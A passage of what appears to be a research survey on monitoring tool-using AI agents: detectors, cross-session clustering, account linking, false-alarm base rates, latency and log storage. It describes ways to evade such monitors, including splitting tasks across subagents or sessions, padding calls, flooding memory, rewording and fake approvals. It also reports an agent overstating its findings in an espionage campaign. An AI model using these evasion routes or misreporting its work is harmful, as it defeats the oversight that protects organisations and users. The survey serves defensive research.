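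AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms an organisation would get, because that depends on the score threshold for raising an alarm. At the standard threshold, XGBoost caught 92.7% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the harmless ones. The random forest caught 96.6% but wrongly flagged 19.1%, despite an almost identical AUROC. Zavrak cites an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that flagged 66.7% of harmless ones.

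### Did the detectors learn to recognise attacks?

Eight language models produced the harmless sessions in RAS-Eval, but all the attacks targeted one, GLM-4-Flash. A detector might therefore have learned to recognise that model's style. Zavrak checked whether metadata could identify GLM-4-Flash among the harmless sessions and got an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing. But the check didn't cover content, where a model's style would show. A test on GLM-4-Flash alone would settle this, but that model produced too few harmless sessions.

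It seems unlikely that the target model's style explains most of the score, because detection rates differed widely between kinds of attack on the same model. In one test split, the best graph network caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both arguments and results, 81.8% of those that changed only results, and 36.8% of those that changed only arguments. GLM-4-Flash was the target in all three groups, so a detector that mainly recognised the model should have caught them at similar rates. However, the last group had only 57 sessions, and the tree models may have behaved differently.

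A bigger worry is that the same attack text can appear in both the training and test sets, even when sessions are divided by task. All the attacks in RAS-Eval come from 58 templates, two for each of 29 tools, and Fu and colleagues deliberately kept the injected content for each tool identical. Two calendar tasks, one in each set, can therefore contain the same planted text. The 0.975 may largely measure how well a detector recognises familiar attack text in an unfamiliar task. Holding back some templates from training would be a fairer test of new attacks.

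ATBench, Zavrak's other dataset, probably gives a better idea of how such detectors handle varied attacks. It has 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions with 2,084 different tools, and people selected each session individually. The attacks include prompt injections, malicious tools and attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. The best detector, a random forest, reached an AUROC of 0.784. It caught 61.3% of the attacked sessions and flagged 21.1% of the harmless ones.

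ATBench's smaller size makes learning harder, but doesn't seem to fully explain the lower score. When Zavrak trained a graph network on a quarter of the RAS-Eval labels, roughly as many sessions as in ATBench, it still scored 0.827 on RAS-Eval, compared with 0.733 on ATBench. Mixing the two datasets with harmless sessions from a third source raised the best score to 0.986. Zavrak cautions against giving this result much weight, because the added sessions came from a different agent framework and the detector may have recognised the source.

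A company that wants to train its own detector will have plenty of harmless recordings and very few attacked ones. Zavrak tried training a model on harmless recordings alone before adding labelled examples. This pretraining didn't help. With a tenth of the labels, the model scored 0.686 on RAS-Eval, while one trained from scratch scored 0.800.

All these detectors score a session only after it ends, so they couldn't have stopped the email at 09:14:09. A version that rescored the session after every call might have, but Zavrak has not built one, and it would have less evidence to work with.

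### Looking inside the model

*MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that can examine a tool call before it runs, because it uses the model's internal calculations. Attention, a mechanism in language models, sets how much weight each part of the context gets as the model produces its output. The detector uses those weights to estimate how strongly the user's request and each tool description influenced a call.

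Normally the request and the description of the called tool have the most influence. MindGuard compares every other tool with those two:

α = *w*(other tool) / (*w*(user's request) + *w*(called tool))

Here *w* is the estimated influence on the call. If α is above a chosen threshold for any tool, MindGuard flags the call and identifies that tool as the source. It can therefore detect tool shadowing, where the malicious description belongs to a tool the agent never calls.

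Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on poisoned tool descriptions for real MCP servers. They mainly measured average precision, or how well a detector ranks attacked calls above normal ones, where 100% is a perfect score. MindGuard scored between 94% and 99% when the normal calls came from sessions with no malicious descriptions. It averaged 93.2% when the normal calls came from sessions where a malicious description was present but the model did not follow it. With one small model, Qwen3-8B, and a strict threshold, MindGuard caught 91.2% of only 68 poisoned calls and flagged 0.9% of normal ones. The check takes less than a second.

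MindGuard works only with access to the model's attention weights. An organisation that runs an open-weight model has them, but customers of a closed model depend on its provider to run the check. The tests used only small open models. They also covered only malicious tool descriptions, so they don't show whether MindGuard would catch instructions in a social media post.

A classifier can look for attacks using only the tools' descriptions. Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) trained several such classifiers in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, and some separated malicious descriptions from harmless ones without error. AI-Infra-Guard caught only four in ten malicious descriptions, though on different data. However, these classifiers don't show whether a description affected a particular tool call.

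### A language model as reviewer

An organisation can have another language model review the agent's work instead of training a detector on labelled attacks. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for teams of agents. The system turns OpenTelemetry records into a graph of agents, tools and the messages between them. Language models then check the messages for malicious instructions and the agents for actions outside their roles. The system also compares each path through the graph with a library of known attack paths. If a path looks suspicious but none of its steps does, a member of the security team decides.

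Before the system goes into use, a language model drafts the lists of normal and suspicious behaviour, and security experts correct them. This takes more skilled work than training a classifier, but the organisation doesn't need thousands of labelled sessions.

One of the two case studies is an email assistant that can reply to simple messages without asking the user. In an attack, a malicious email makes it send a reply with false information. This follows the same sequence of steps as a legitimate automatic reply, so SentinelAgent has to find the attack in the content of the messages. SentinelAgent detected the attacks that He and colleagues staged in both case studies, but they report no detection rate or false alarm rate. The reviewing model also reads the attacker's text, and the design assumes that nobody has compromised the model.

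### Detectors for several servers

Another reason RAS-Eval is weak evidence about cross-server attacks is that Fu and colleagues kept its tasks short. Most need one to three tool calls. Zavrak doesn't count how many sessions used more than one server. Maloyan and Namiot ran up to five servers at once, and with five, attacks disrupted other servers' work in 72.4% of cases. But they measured only how often attacks succeeded and didn't test whether a detector would notice them.

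*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on sessions that actually cross servers. One of its two test agents recommends hospital departments to patients and uses 20 MCP servers: one for triage, 18 for individual departments and one for files. The other handles purchase requests through four servers.

TraceAegis uses a gateway's records to learn how an agent normally works. It first works out which tools the agent calls in a fixed order and which it can call in either order. It then uses a language model to summarise the circumstances in which each sequence occurs, for example that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. If a new session calls tools in an unfamiliar order, TraceAegis flags it immediately. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the session's circumstances match the summary.

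In the hospital test, the best version had an F1 score of 0.965. The published figures imply that it caught 289 of 300 abnormal sessions and wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 harmless ones. For purchase requests, the best F1 score was 0.936. The order of calls mattered here, unlike in Zavrak's experiments. When Liu and colleagues removed the part that works out the order, the best hospital score fell from 0.965 to 0.756. This makes sense for an agent that follows a fixed procedure, because a call out of order is itself unusual.

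Some of the abnormal sessions were thefts or malicious commands, but half were subtler errors, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The scores therefore don't show how well TraceAegis detects data theft. Liu and colleagues also tried it at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 abnormal sequences created by the company's testers, including one in which a planted settings file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. Liu and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate for this test.

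A general assistant has no fixed procedure. One user may ask it to read a file and email it, and the next may ask for something nobody has requested before. A profile of normal behaviour would either allow so many sequences that the conference theft might fit one, or flag much ordinary work.

Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) propose ChainWatch, a detector that looks for the stages of an attack. It would sit between the client and its servers and describe each call with 20 numbers, including one for whether the call crosses from one server to another. A hidden Markov model, which infers unseen stages from a sequence of observations, would then assign the call to one of six stages, from exploring the available tools to sending data out. One rule would raise a warning when flows of sensitive data involve two or more servers. Another would block a call that sends out recently read sensitive data.

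ChainWatch is only a design, and Narayan and colleagues have not measured its performance. They say no benchmark contains labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack. The TraceAegis data comes fairly close, but it includes many misdirected requests that are not attacks. Instead of testing ChainWatch, Narayan and colleagues trace five attacks through its rules by hand. At least one is easier to detect than the original, because their version of the WhatsApp attack ends with a call to a tool named `redirect_all_messages`, whereas Invariant Labs' attack used the ordinary tool for sending a message.

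ChainWatch would also check only the last ten calls, and its rule for blocking outgoing data would apply only if the agent had read the data within the previous five. Narayan and colleagues chose the ten-call window because the documented attacks took four to seven calls. An attacker could get around both limits by having the agent make enough harmless calls between reading the data and sending it.

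## How are attacks found that span many sessions, accounts or clients?

An attacker can evade ChainWatch by ending the session and starting another, or by opening a second account, which is simpler than padding a session with harmless calls. Each session's record may then contain only a fragment of the attack, even if the record is complete and has a trace identifier on every call.

The user was the victim in the thefts described so far, but is often the attacker when an attack spans many sessions or accounts. The model provider is then usually the only party that holds all the pieces of the attack.

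### An espionage campaign in small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. It used Claude Code with MCP servers for running commands remotely, controlling a browser and analysing code.

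The group's software split each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as looking for weaknesses, testing passwords or extracting data, and gave them to separate Claude subagents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Only the group's software tracked the whole attack and combined the results from different sessions.

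Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in or deciding which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. The operators had to check Claude's work because it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

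Anthropic says it eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, using Claude to help analyse the data and banning accounts as they identified them. Some of their evidence was visible only across many requests. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, which suggested that it was sorting stolen data rather than writing explanations for a human reader. Anthropic doesn't explain how the investigators linked the accounts.

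Attackers have continued to divide their work this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that in one of them, a lead agent divided the work among parallel subagents and kept a memory of the campaign between sessions.

Dividing a harmful task into steps can also make models more likely to help with it. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models two harmful projects, one of them a phishing kit. When the whole project was in one prompt, 18.7% of attempts produced at least half of what the attacker needed. This rose to 26% when the steps came one at a time in a single conversation, and to 37.4% when each step went to a fresh session. Some models, including GPT-5.4, were hardly affected.

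### How five weak signs add up

Suppose a monitor groups all the sessions in which agents work on the same company's systems, and about one group in a thousand is part of an attack. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability of an attack reaches 50%. In one group, five sessions each show one of the signs below. All the numbers are invented.

| Sign | Attacks that show it | Harmless groups that show it | Ratio |
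| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent catalogues the company's internet-facing systems | 40% | 8% | 5 |
| An agent tests a list of passwords | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Requests arrive several times a second | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| An agent maps the structure of a database | 24% | 6% | 4 |
| An agent sends a large archive to a new address | 20% | 4% | 5 |

The ratio shows how much more common a sign is in attacks than in harmless work. Before the monitor has seen any signs, the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000. Each sign multiplies the odds by its ratio:

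(1 / 1,000) × 5 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 equal a probability of 75%, so the monitor raises the alarm. The strongest single sign, the password testing, gives a probability of 0.6% on its own. Any four of the signs together give at most 43%, so a monitor that missed one of these sessions would not raise the alarm.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent among attacks and among harmless groups, meaning that within either set, seeing one sign doesn't make another more or less likely. If the signs were independent in this way, only about one harmless group in a million would show all five. But companies hire security testers, whose work could easily produce all five. If just one harmless group in 10,000 is an authorised test with all five signs, the combined ratio falls from 3,000 to about 29, and the probability of an attack falls from 75% to less than 3%.

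The calculation also assumes that the five sessions belong together. Among 1,000 harmless groups, about 80 would show the first sign, 50 the second, 100 the third, 60 the fourth and 40 the fifth. That gives 960 million ways to pick one example of each, so a monitor that could combine any sessions would always find something that looked like an attack.

### Grouping sessions that resemble each other

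Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group sessions by their content and ignore which account they came from. Their reasoning is that the parts of an attack tend to resemble each other because they serve the same goal. For each new request, the monitor works as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1. An ordinary monitor would stop here.
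2. The system computes an embedding of the conversation and compares it with the centre of each existing cluster. A cluster is a group of earlier conversations with similar content, from any account.
3. If the nearest cluster is close enough, the conversation joins it and the centre shifts slightly. Otherwise, the conversation starts a new cluster.
4. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious conversations, sorted by score and without exact duplicates. These lists and the cluster centres are the monitor's memory, or state.
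5. The system asks for a second review if the new request has a fairly high score. It also does so if the cluster already holds several conversations above a set score and their highest scores add up to more than a threshold.
6. For the second review, a language model reads the most suspicious excerpts from the cluster together and decides whether to refuse the request. Its instructions treat evidence from several sessions as much stronger than repetition within one.

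The monitor compares each request with the cluster centres rather than with every earlier conversation, so it can work while the agents are running. Most requests never reach the second review. Brown and colleagues report negligible extra delay for about 99% of traffic.

To test the monitor, researchers built an attack in which a supervising model knows the goal and gives subagents narrow tasks that sound like ordinary engineering. The supervisor, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of a set of hard security exercises by itself. With GPT-5.2 subagents doing the disguised tasks, it solved 36.7%. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

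They then mixed such attacks into recorded harmless traffic from coding and web agents, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every malicious one. Both monitors used the same small model as judge. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per malicious one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
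| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The ranges cover several settings of the monitor. The last two rows compare the monitors when both are strict enough to catch 85% of attacks. At that level, clustering halves the false alarms. It also let the monitor catch attacks about 30% earlier, counted in the attacker's turns. These improvements are useful, but Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a large provider probably handles far more than 100 harmless conversations for every malicious one.

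Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings then attacked successive versions of it for two months. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could scatter an attack among neighbouring clusters and delay the second review. The team responded by checking several related clusters for each request. The testers also planted fake approvals in their conversations to mislead the reviewing model, and the monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions.

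The monitor was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules). People who try a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of it, even under new accounts, so the variants are close together.

### How much history should a monitor keep?

A monitor could store the whole history and have a language model read all of it. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether this works better than having the model read a selection. The benchmark has 26 attack scenarios of roughly 20 to 40 sessions, with each attack spread over several of them. It also has 14 plainly harmless scenarios and 14 harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request.

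Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each scenario in three ways, by reading one session at a time, the full log in order, or a memory of at most 50 selected messages. A message is added to the memory only if it is more unusual than 90% of example messages that comply with the agent's rules. If the memory overflows, the software merges the two most similar entries.

Azarafrooz also made a harder version of the attacks. Whenever the model flagged a session on its own, a stronger model reworded that session until it passed or six attempts had failed. The rewording had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses.

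| What the model read | Original attacks caught, of 26 | Reworded attacks caught, of 26 | False alarms on plainly harmless scenarios, of 14 | False alarms on attack-like harmless scenarios, of 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Selected messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The model did surprisingly badly when it read the full log, even though the longest log filled only about 15% of its context window. It caught five of the twelve reworded attacks in which no single session looked suspicious. But it missed six other attacks in which it had flagged a session when reading that session alone, apparently because the surrounding harmless messages made the suspicious ones seem routine.

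Reading the full log also exposes the reviewing model to prompt injection. An attacker can write messages that each look innocent in their own session but form an instruction to the model when the log joins them.

The selected messages gave the best results on the reworded attacks, but this is only weak evidence of how small a memory can be. No attack scenario had more than 40 messages, so the 50-entry memory never filled up during an attack. The improvement must have come from leaving out routine messages or from the different instructions given to the model with the selection. Azarafrooz acknowledges that the benchmark can't separate these two causes, and that with so few scenarios the differences between the methods are only rough indications. The rewording was also aimed at the judge that read single sessions, and an attacker who knew about the filter could target the filter instead.

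Isak and Dressman tested a memory small enough to overflow. It kept the 20 messages that most resembled descriptions of known attacks, and a language model judged them together. An attacker can flood such a memory by repeating one part of the attack until the copies push out the other parts. With 25 copies of one session's messages, the share of attacks caught fell from 59% to 43%, though it was 71% with 15 copies. The duplicate check in Brown and colleagues' clusters would remove exact copies, but not reworded ones.

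Their own system, Magnet, stores a checklist for each user instead of messages. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model marks which components the agent actually produced, and Magnet adds them to the user's checklist:

*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ

Each *v* is one session's row of yes-or-no marks, and ∨ means a component counts as present if any session produced it. Repeating a session therefore does not change the checklist. Magnet flags the user once the checklist contains a large enough share of the components of any one attack. It caught 66% of attacks with 25 copies, compared with 73% without copies.

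In the main test of 336 scenarios, judging sessions separately caught 44.6% of attacks, the 20-message memory caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Most of the gain came from looking across sessions at all. The checklist's main advantage is that it is hard to flood.

The checklist can't detect an attack that the experts didn't think of. Its marks also never expire, so a web developer who builds login pages one month and email software the next may slowly collect the components of a phishing kit. Adding harmless sessions didn't hurt Magnet much in the tests, but those sessions came mostly from general chat, not from years of one developer's work.

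### One attack, several agents

An attack's fragments can also be spread across agents that cooperate on one task. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a manager agent divides a task among three subagents with their own tools. The attacker controls some of the tools, and each of these attaches a piece of an encrypted program to a genuine result. No agent ever holds the whole program. After the agents finish, a separate component that the attacker also controls collects the pieces, decrypts them and runs the program.

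The team trained a classifier on simple statistics of the text, such as how random it looks, and reapplied it after every step of a run. It flagged 99.5% of the 428 successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps left before the agents finished. An alarm at that point can prevent the attack if a trusted part of the system can stop the run before the attacker's component gets the pieces.

The classifier flagged 1.1% of runs that contained no malicious pieces and 27.6% of all runs in which the attack did not succeed. Most of the difference comes from 553 runs that contained malicious pieces but in which the program never ran. The two rates imply that the classifier flagged about 80% of those runs, which isn't really a problem because a security team would want to know about them.

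The result is weaker evidence for joint monitoring than it first appears, because a second classifier that read only the current step caught 93.7% to 100% of the attacks at a similar false alarm rate. Encrypted text is long and looks random, so the classifier could usually detect an attack from one piece.

Fernandez Arias and colleagues then disguised the pieces as ordinary English words and stopped both classifiers from using the length of the text. The whole-run classifier caught only 44.4% of attacks, and the single-step classifier only 30.4%. This fits the limit that Hu and Wang proved, under which looking at records together matters most when each record looks normal. The classifiers also did poorly on unfamiliar tools, even without the disguise. A classifier trained on the encrypted attacks in one set of tools flagged essentially no attacks in the other at its usual threshold.

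### What links two accounts?

Magnet keeps a separate checklist for each user ID, so an attacker who opens a second account starts with an empty one. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through things that are harder to get many of, such as payment cards, devices, sign-in tokens and internet addresses. Linking is easier for a company that monitors its own employees' agents, because its sign-in system can tie a desktop assistant and a code editor to the same person.

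Each of these links can also join people who have nothing to do with each other. A family may share a card, and everyone in an office may share an internet address. The links can form chains too. If Ana shares a card with Ben, and Ben shares an office address with Chloe, a program that merges all linked accounts will treat Ana and Chloe as one actor although they have never met.

A wrong merger is especially harmful when a monitor adds up weak signs. Suppose five people in a shared office each show one of the five signs in the table, for unrelated reasons. None of them comes close to the threshold alone. If the monitor merges them, it calculates a 75% chance of an attack and may block all five.

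Shared content sometimes links accounts more strongly than shared equipment does. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied campaigns that use many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a rival model on them. One campaign made more than 151 million exchanges through over 3,500 accounts in three months. Anthropic linked the accounts because they all used the same fixed prompt. Another campaign passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Those requests may look exactly like ordinary use because they came from real customers.

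Khilar tested whether a provider could link accounts from their questions alone. The test added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to real chat records. In 17 weeks of held-out test data, the best detector caught the simplest campaigns every week. When half of each account's questions were copied from real users, it caught the campaigns in 50–57% of weeks. It raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign.

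However, the attacker's accounts made up 14–50% of all accounts in the main tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, which is more realistic for a large provider, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. The best detector's success rate also fell from 98% to 32% when the attacker started slowly during the weeks when the detector was learning what normal traffic looked like.

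Coordinated attacks are hard to detect mainly because ordinary people coordinate too. Students in one class ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts send similar questions from several accounts. In Khilar's final test, a harmless team evaluating a model from ten accounts set off the best detector as often as the simplest campaigns did.

Khilar proves a limit on what any detector can do about this. Suppose a harmless group whose questions look exactly like the campaign's appears in a share π of weeks, independently of other traffic. If the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, then

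chance of catching the campaign ≤ α / π

If false alarms occur in 1% of weeks and a harmless lookalike appears in 20% of weeks, the provider can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Better software can't raise this limit using only the questions, so the provider needs other evidence that distinguishes the campaign from the lookalike.

Questions are more useful for finding further accounts once a provider has linked some by other means. When Khilar gave the software 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96–100% of the full set. That is probably the best case, because the software was also given the number of accounts to look for and a threshold chosen using the test data.

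A planted marker can provide a first link between an agent and a session without relying on resemblance. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes how to trace an unknown agent by placing a distinctive marker in material it reads. The model provider then searches for the marker in sessions active at that time. A long random string is very unlikely to appear by chance in an unrelated person's session. The method requires somebody to notice the agent first, and the provider has to agree to search its customers' conversations.

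Because most links are less certain than that, it makes sense for a monitor to record why it linked two accounts and how reliable the link is. An analyst can then check whether an alarm would still be raised without the least reliable link. Khilar recommends human review before a provider acts on an alarm. In one set of tests, 94–100% of the accounts the software flagged belonged to the campaign, but the software flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. Banning the flagged accounts automatically would have left most of the campaign running and shown the attacker which accounts the provider had found.

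## What does joint monitoring cost in false alarms, delay and storage?

Khilar's advice to have people review alarms works only if there are few enough alarms for them to review. Attacks are probably so rare among agent sessions that even a good detector's alarms will mostly be false. Monitoring also makes agents wait, takes up storage and adds a central system that can fail.

### Why most alarms are false

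Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. Each day it will raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 alarms will be for a real attack.

If *p* is the share of sessions that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

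share of alarms that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

For half the alarms to be real, the detector can wrongly flag only 9 of the 999,990 harmless sessions, or about one in 111,000.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 50% |

Catching more attacks hardly changes this. A detector that found all ten would add one true alarm to the 10,000 false ones.

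*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses the example of a small office whose computers each day write a million log records in total and face two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of all alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention. Axelsson also predicted that the problem would get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions.

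The detectors tested on agents have far higher false positive rates than these. Zavrak's best one wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions, which would mean about 71,000 false alarms a day at this provider. The tests are also too small to show that a detector's rate is low enough. If a detector flags none of *n* harmless sessions, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). RAS-Eval has 605 harmless sessions, so flagging none of them would show only that the rate was below 0.5%. Demonstrating a rate of one in 111,000 would take about 333,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

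It also matters whether a published false-alarm rate applies to sessions or single calls. *TraceLab* (2026) analyses real logs from two coding agents, with 432,510 tool calls and an average of 10.8 calls per user request. If its errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of calls would interrupt almost 10% of ten-call requests.

Smaller organisations have fewer alarms but also fewer people to check them. If a company's 1,000 employees each start ten sessions a day, a 1% false alarm rate gives 100 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, these would take 25 hours to check. At the provider's attack rate, the company would have one attack every ten days.

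Nobody knows the real attack rate, and it probably varies widely between an agent that reads strangers' posts and one that works only on internal files. If attacks were 100 times as common, about 8% of the alarms at a 1% false positive rate would be real.

### Reviewing in stages

An organisation can send the first detector's alarms to a second detector that is slower but more thorough. Suppose the second detector receives the provider's 10,009 alarms, catches 90% of the attacks among them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. About 8 attacks and 100 false alarms remain, few enough for people to read. The second detector also has to examine only 1% of all sessions. But the two detectors together catch 81% of attacks, compared with 90% for the first alone.

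The second stage will probably do worse than this, because the harmless sessions that reach it are the ones that most resemble attacks. If it wrongly kept 20% of them, 2,000 false alarms would remain. The second stage helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. For example, the first stage might look only at which tools a session used, while the second reads the content or asks the user whether they meant to send the email.

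*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies this idea to individual calls. Fixed rules decide most of them, and those that need more judgement go to a classifier and then to a language model with a limited budget. An attacker might try to use up that budget, and Fokou's threat model includes attempts to exhaust the checking system. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) recommends a similar approach to finding faults, which checks every run using signals that take little compute and uses a language model for the ambiguous ones. It advises against stopping a run automatically at the first warning, because some runs recover.

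Another option is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that when intruders are rare, a user who sets off a good detector may still be more likely honest than not. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. Waiting makes sense for a campaign that lasts weeks, but the conference theft was complete seven seconds after the search.

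### Checking before a call or afterwards

Reviewing the theft afterwards would be too late to stop the email but could still limit the damage, for instance if the company cancels the stolen API keys before anyone uses them. Fokou's system also saves the existing state before a destructive action, so an operator can restore a deleted file, but neither measure can take back a leaked chat history.

Checking a tool call before it runs makes the agent wait. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, timed the same policy check in four places: inside the agent's program, in a hook (a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call), in a web proxy and in an MCP gateway. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, built a gateway into the core of an experimental operating system that applies fixed rules and then a small language model. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for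 MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) measured a check that runs entirely in memory, and *Cartograph* (2026) measured a simple gateway that forwards calls.

| Check | Typical delay per call | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Son, fixed rules | 0.011 ms | Five layers of rules and a log entry |
| *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* | 0.118 ms | The check alone, without storage, tracing or remote services |
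| *Cartograph* | 5 ms | The gateway's own work, over ten trials |
| Shaw, inside the agent's program | 39.5 ms | The decision and a stored record of it |
| Shaw, hook | 43.9 ms | The same |
| Shaw, web proxy | 54.7 ms | The same, plus an extra network step |
| Shaw, MCP gateway | 91.8 ms | The same, plus an extra network step |
| Son, language model | 332–556 ms | One judgement by a small model |

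These figures come from different machines and cover different work, so we can compare their orders of magnitude but can't rank them. Shaw used one laptop, and the test setup probably inflated the proxy and gateway times. For a request with 10.8 calls in a row, Shaw's gateway would add about one second, and Son's faster models would add almost four seconds.

In Son's test of 37 dangerous and 64 harmless calls, the gateway blocked 30 of the dangerous calls with the slow language-model check and 10 with rules alone. It also blocked nine harmless calls with the model, and the published scores imply the same number without it. Adding the model therefore blocked 20 more dangerous calls with no net increase in false alarms, though 64 harmless calls is a small sample.

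*MAP* (2026) describes a monitor for MCP servers that run on databases. The monitor increased the median query time by only 1.5%, but it increased the 99th percentile, the time that one query in a hundred exceeds, by 39.6%. The server also handled 13.6% fewer queries per second with the monitor running.

Capacity is a harder limit for Son's gateway, which checks calls one at a time, at about 2.8 a second. A company with 1,000 employees whose agents each make 200 calls in an eight-hour day would average about seven calls a second, so it would need at least three such checkers, and more at busy times.

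A gateway can also affect speed for reasons unrelated to security. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP gateways with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools connected. Gateways that put every tool into the model's context were faster with few tools but slowed down as the list grew. Those that let the agent search for tools needed extra steps at first but handled long lists better.

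A host could limit the delay by running the slow check only on calls that send data out or change something. Reads would go ahead immediately, and a wrongly blocked call would interrupt less work. A monitor that blocks calls interrupts the user with each false alarm, as AGATE did when it denied harmless file processing. Zhang and colleagues have not measured the delay that AGATE adds to live calls. Their published speed, 5,033 events in 0.24 seconds, is for rebuilding graphs from stored records.

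### How much storage does a log need?

If each of the company's 200,000 daily calls produces 20 KB of arguments and results, storing them all adds 4 GB to the log each day. Storing only 1 KB of metadata per call adds 0.2 GB.

Measurements suggest that metadata can be smaller or larger than this. Son's log fits about 30,000 records into 4 MB, or roughly 0.14 KB each, because it stores a hash of the arguments instead of the arguments. The controller tested in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) wrote 10,003 log entries for 2,000 tasks, and its memory use grew by 7.7 MB. Each entry took less than 1 KB, but each task produced about five entries.

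Storage for content is harder to estimate. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) ran the same script through several agent frameworks. The script made three reads, which returned 182.7 KB in total. LlamaIndex stored little more than that, LangGraph stored 592 KB and InfiAgent stored 1,254 KB. These figures are for the frameworks' own working files rather than security logs, but a log can grow in the same way.

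| What the log keeps | Per call | For 200,000 calls a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief record with a hash of the arguments | 0.14 KB | 0.03 GB |
| Metadata, as assumed above | 1 KB | 0.2 GB |
| Five entries per task, counting a task as a call | 4 KB | 0.8 GB |
| Content, as assumed above | 20 KB | 4 GB |
| Content of the scripted reads, stored once | 61 KB | 12 GB |
| The same reads, as stored by InfiAgent | 418 KB | 84 GB |

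Logs often grow quickly because the system saves the whole context every time the model runs. If each of *n* calls adds *s* KB to the context, the log stores *s* + 2*s* + … + *ns*, or *sn*(*n* + 1)/2 KB. Ten calls that each add 20 KB therefore take up 1,100 KB. Storing each result once and referring to it afterwards would reduce this to about 200 KB.

The assumed 200 calls a day is probably high for most office staff. At TraceLab's average number of calls per request, it is about 19 requests a day to a coding agent.

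### What sampling and short retention lose

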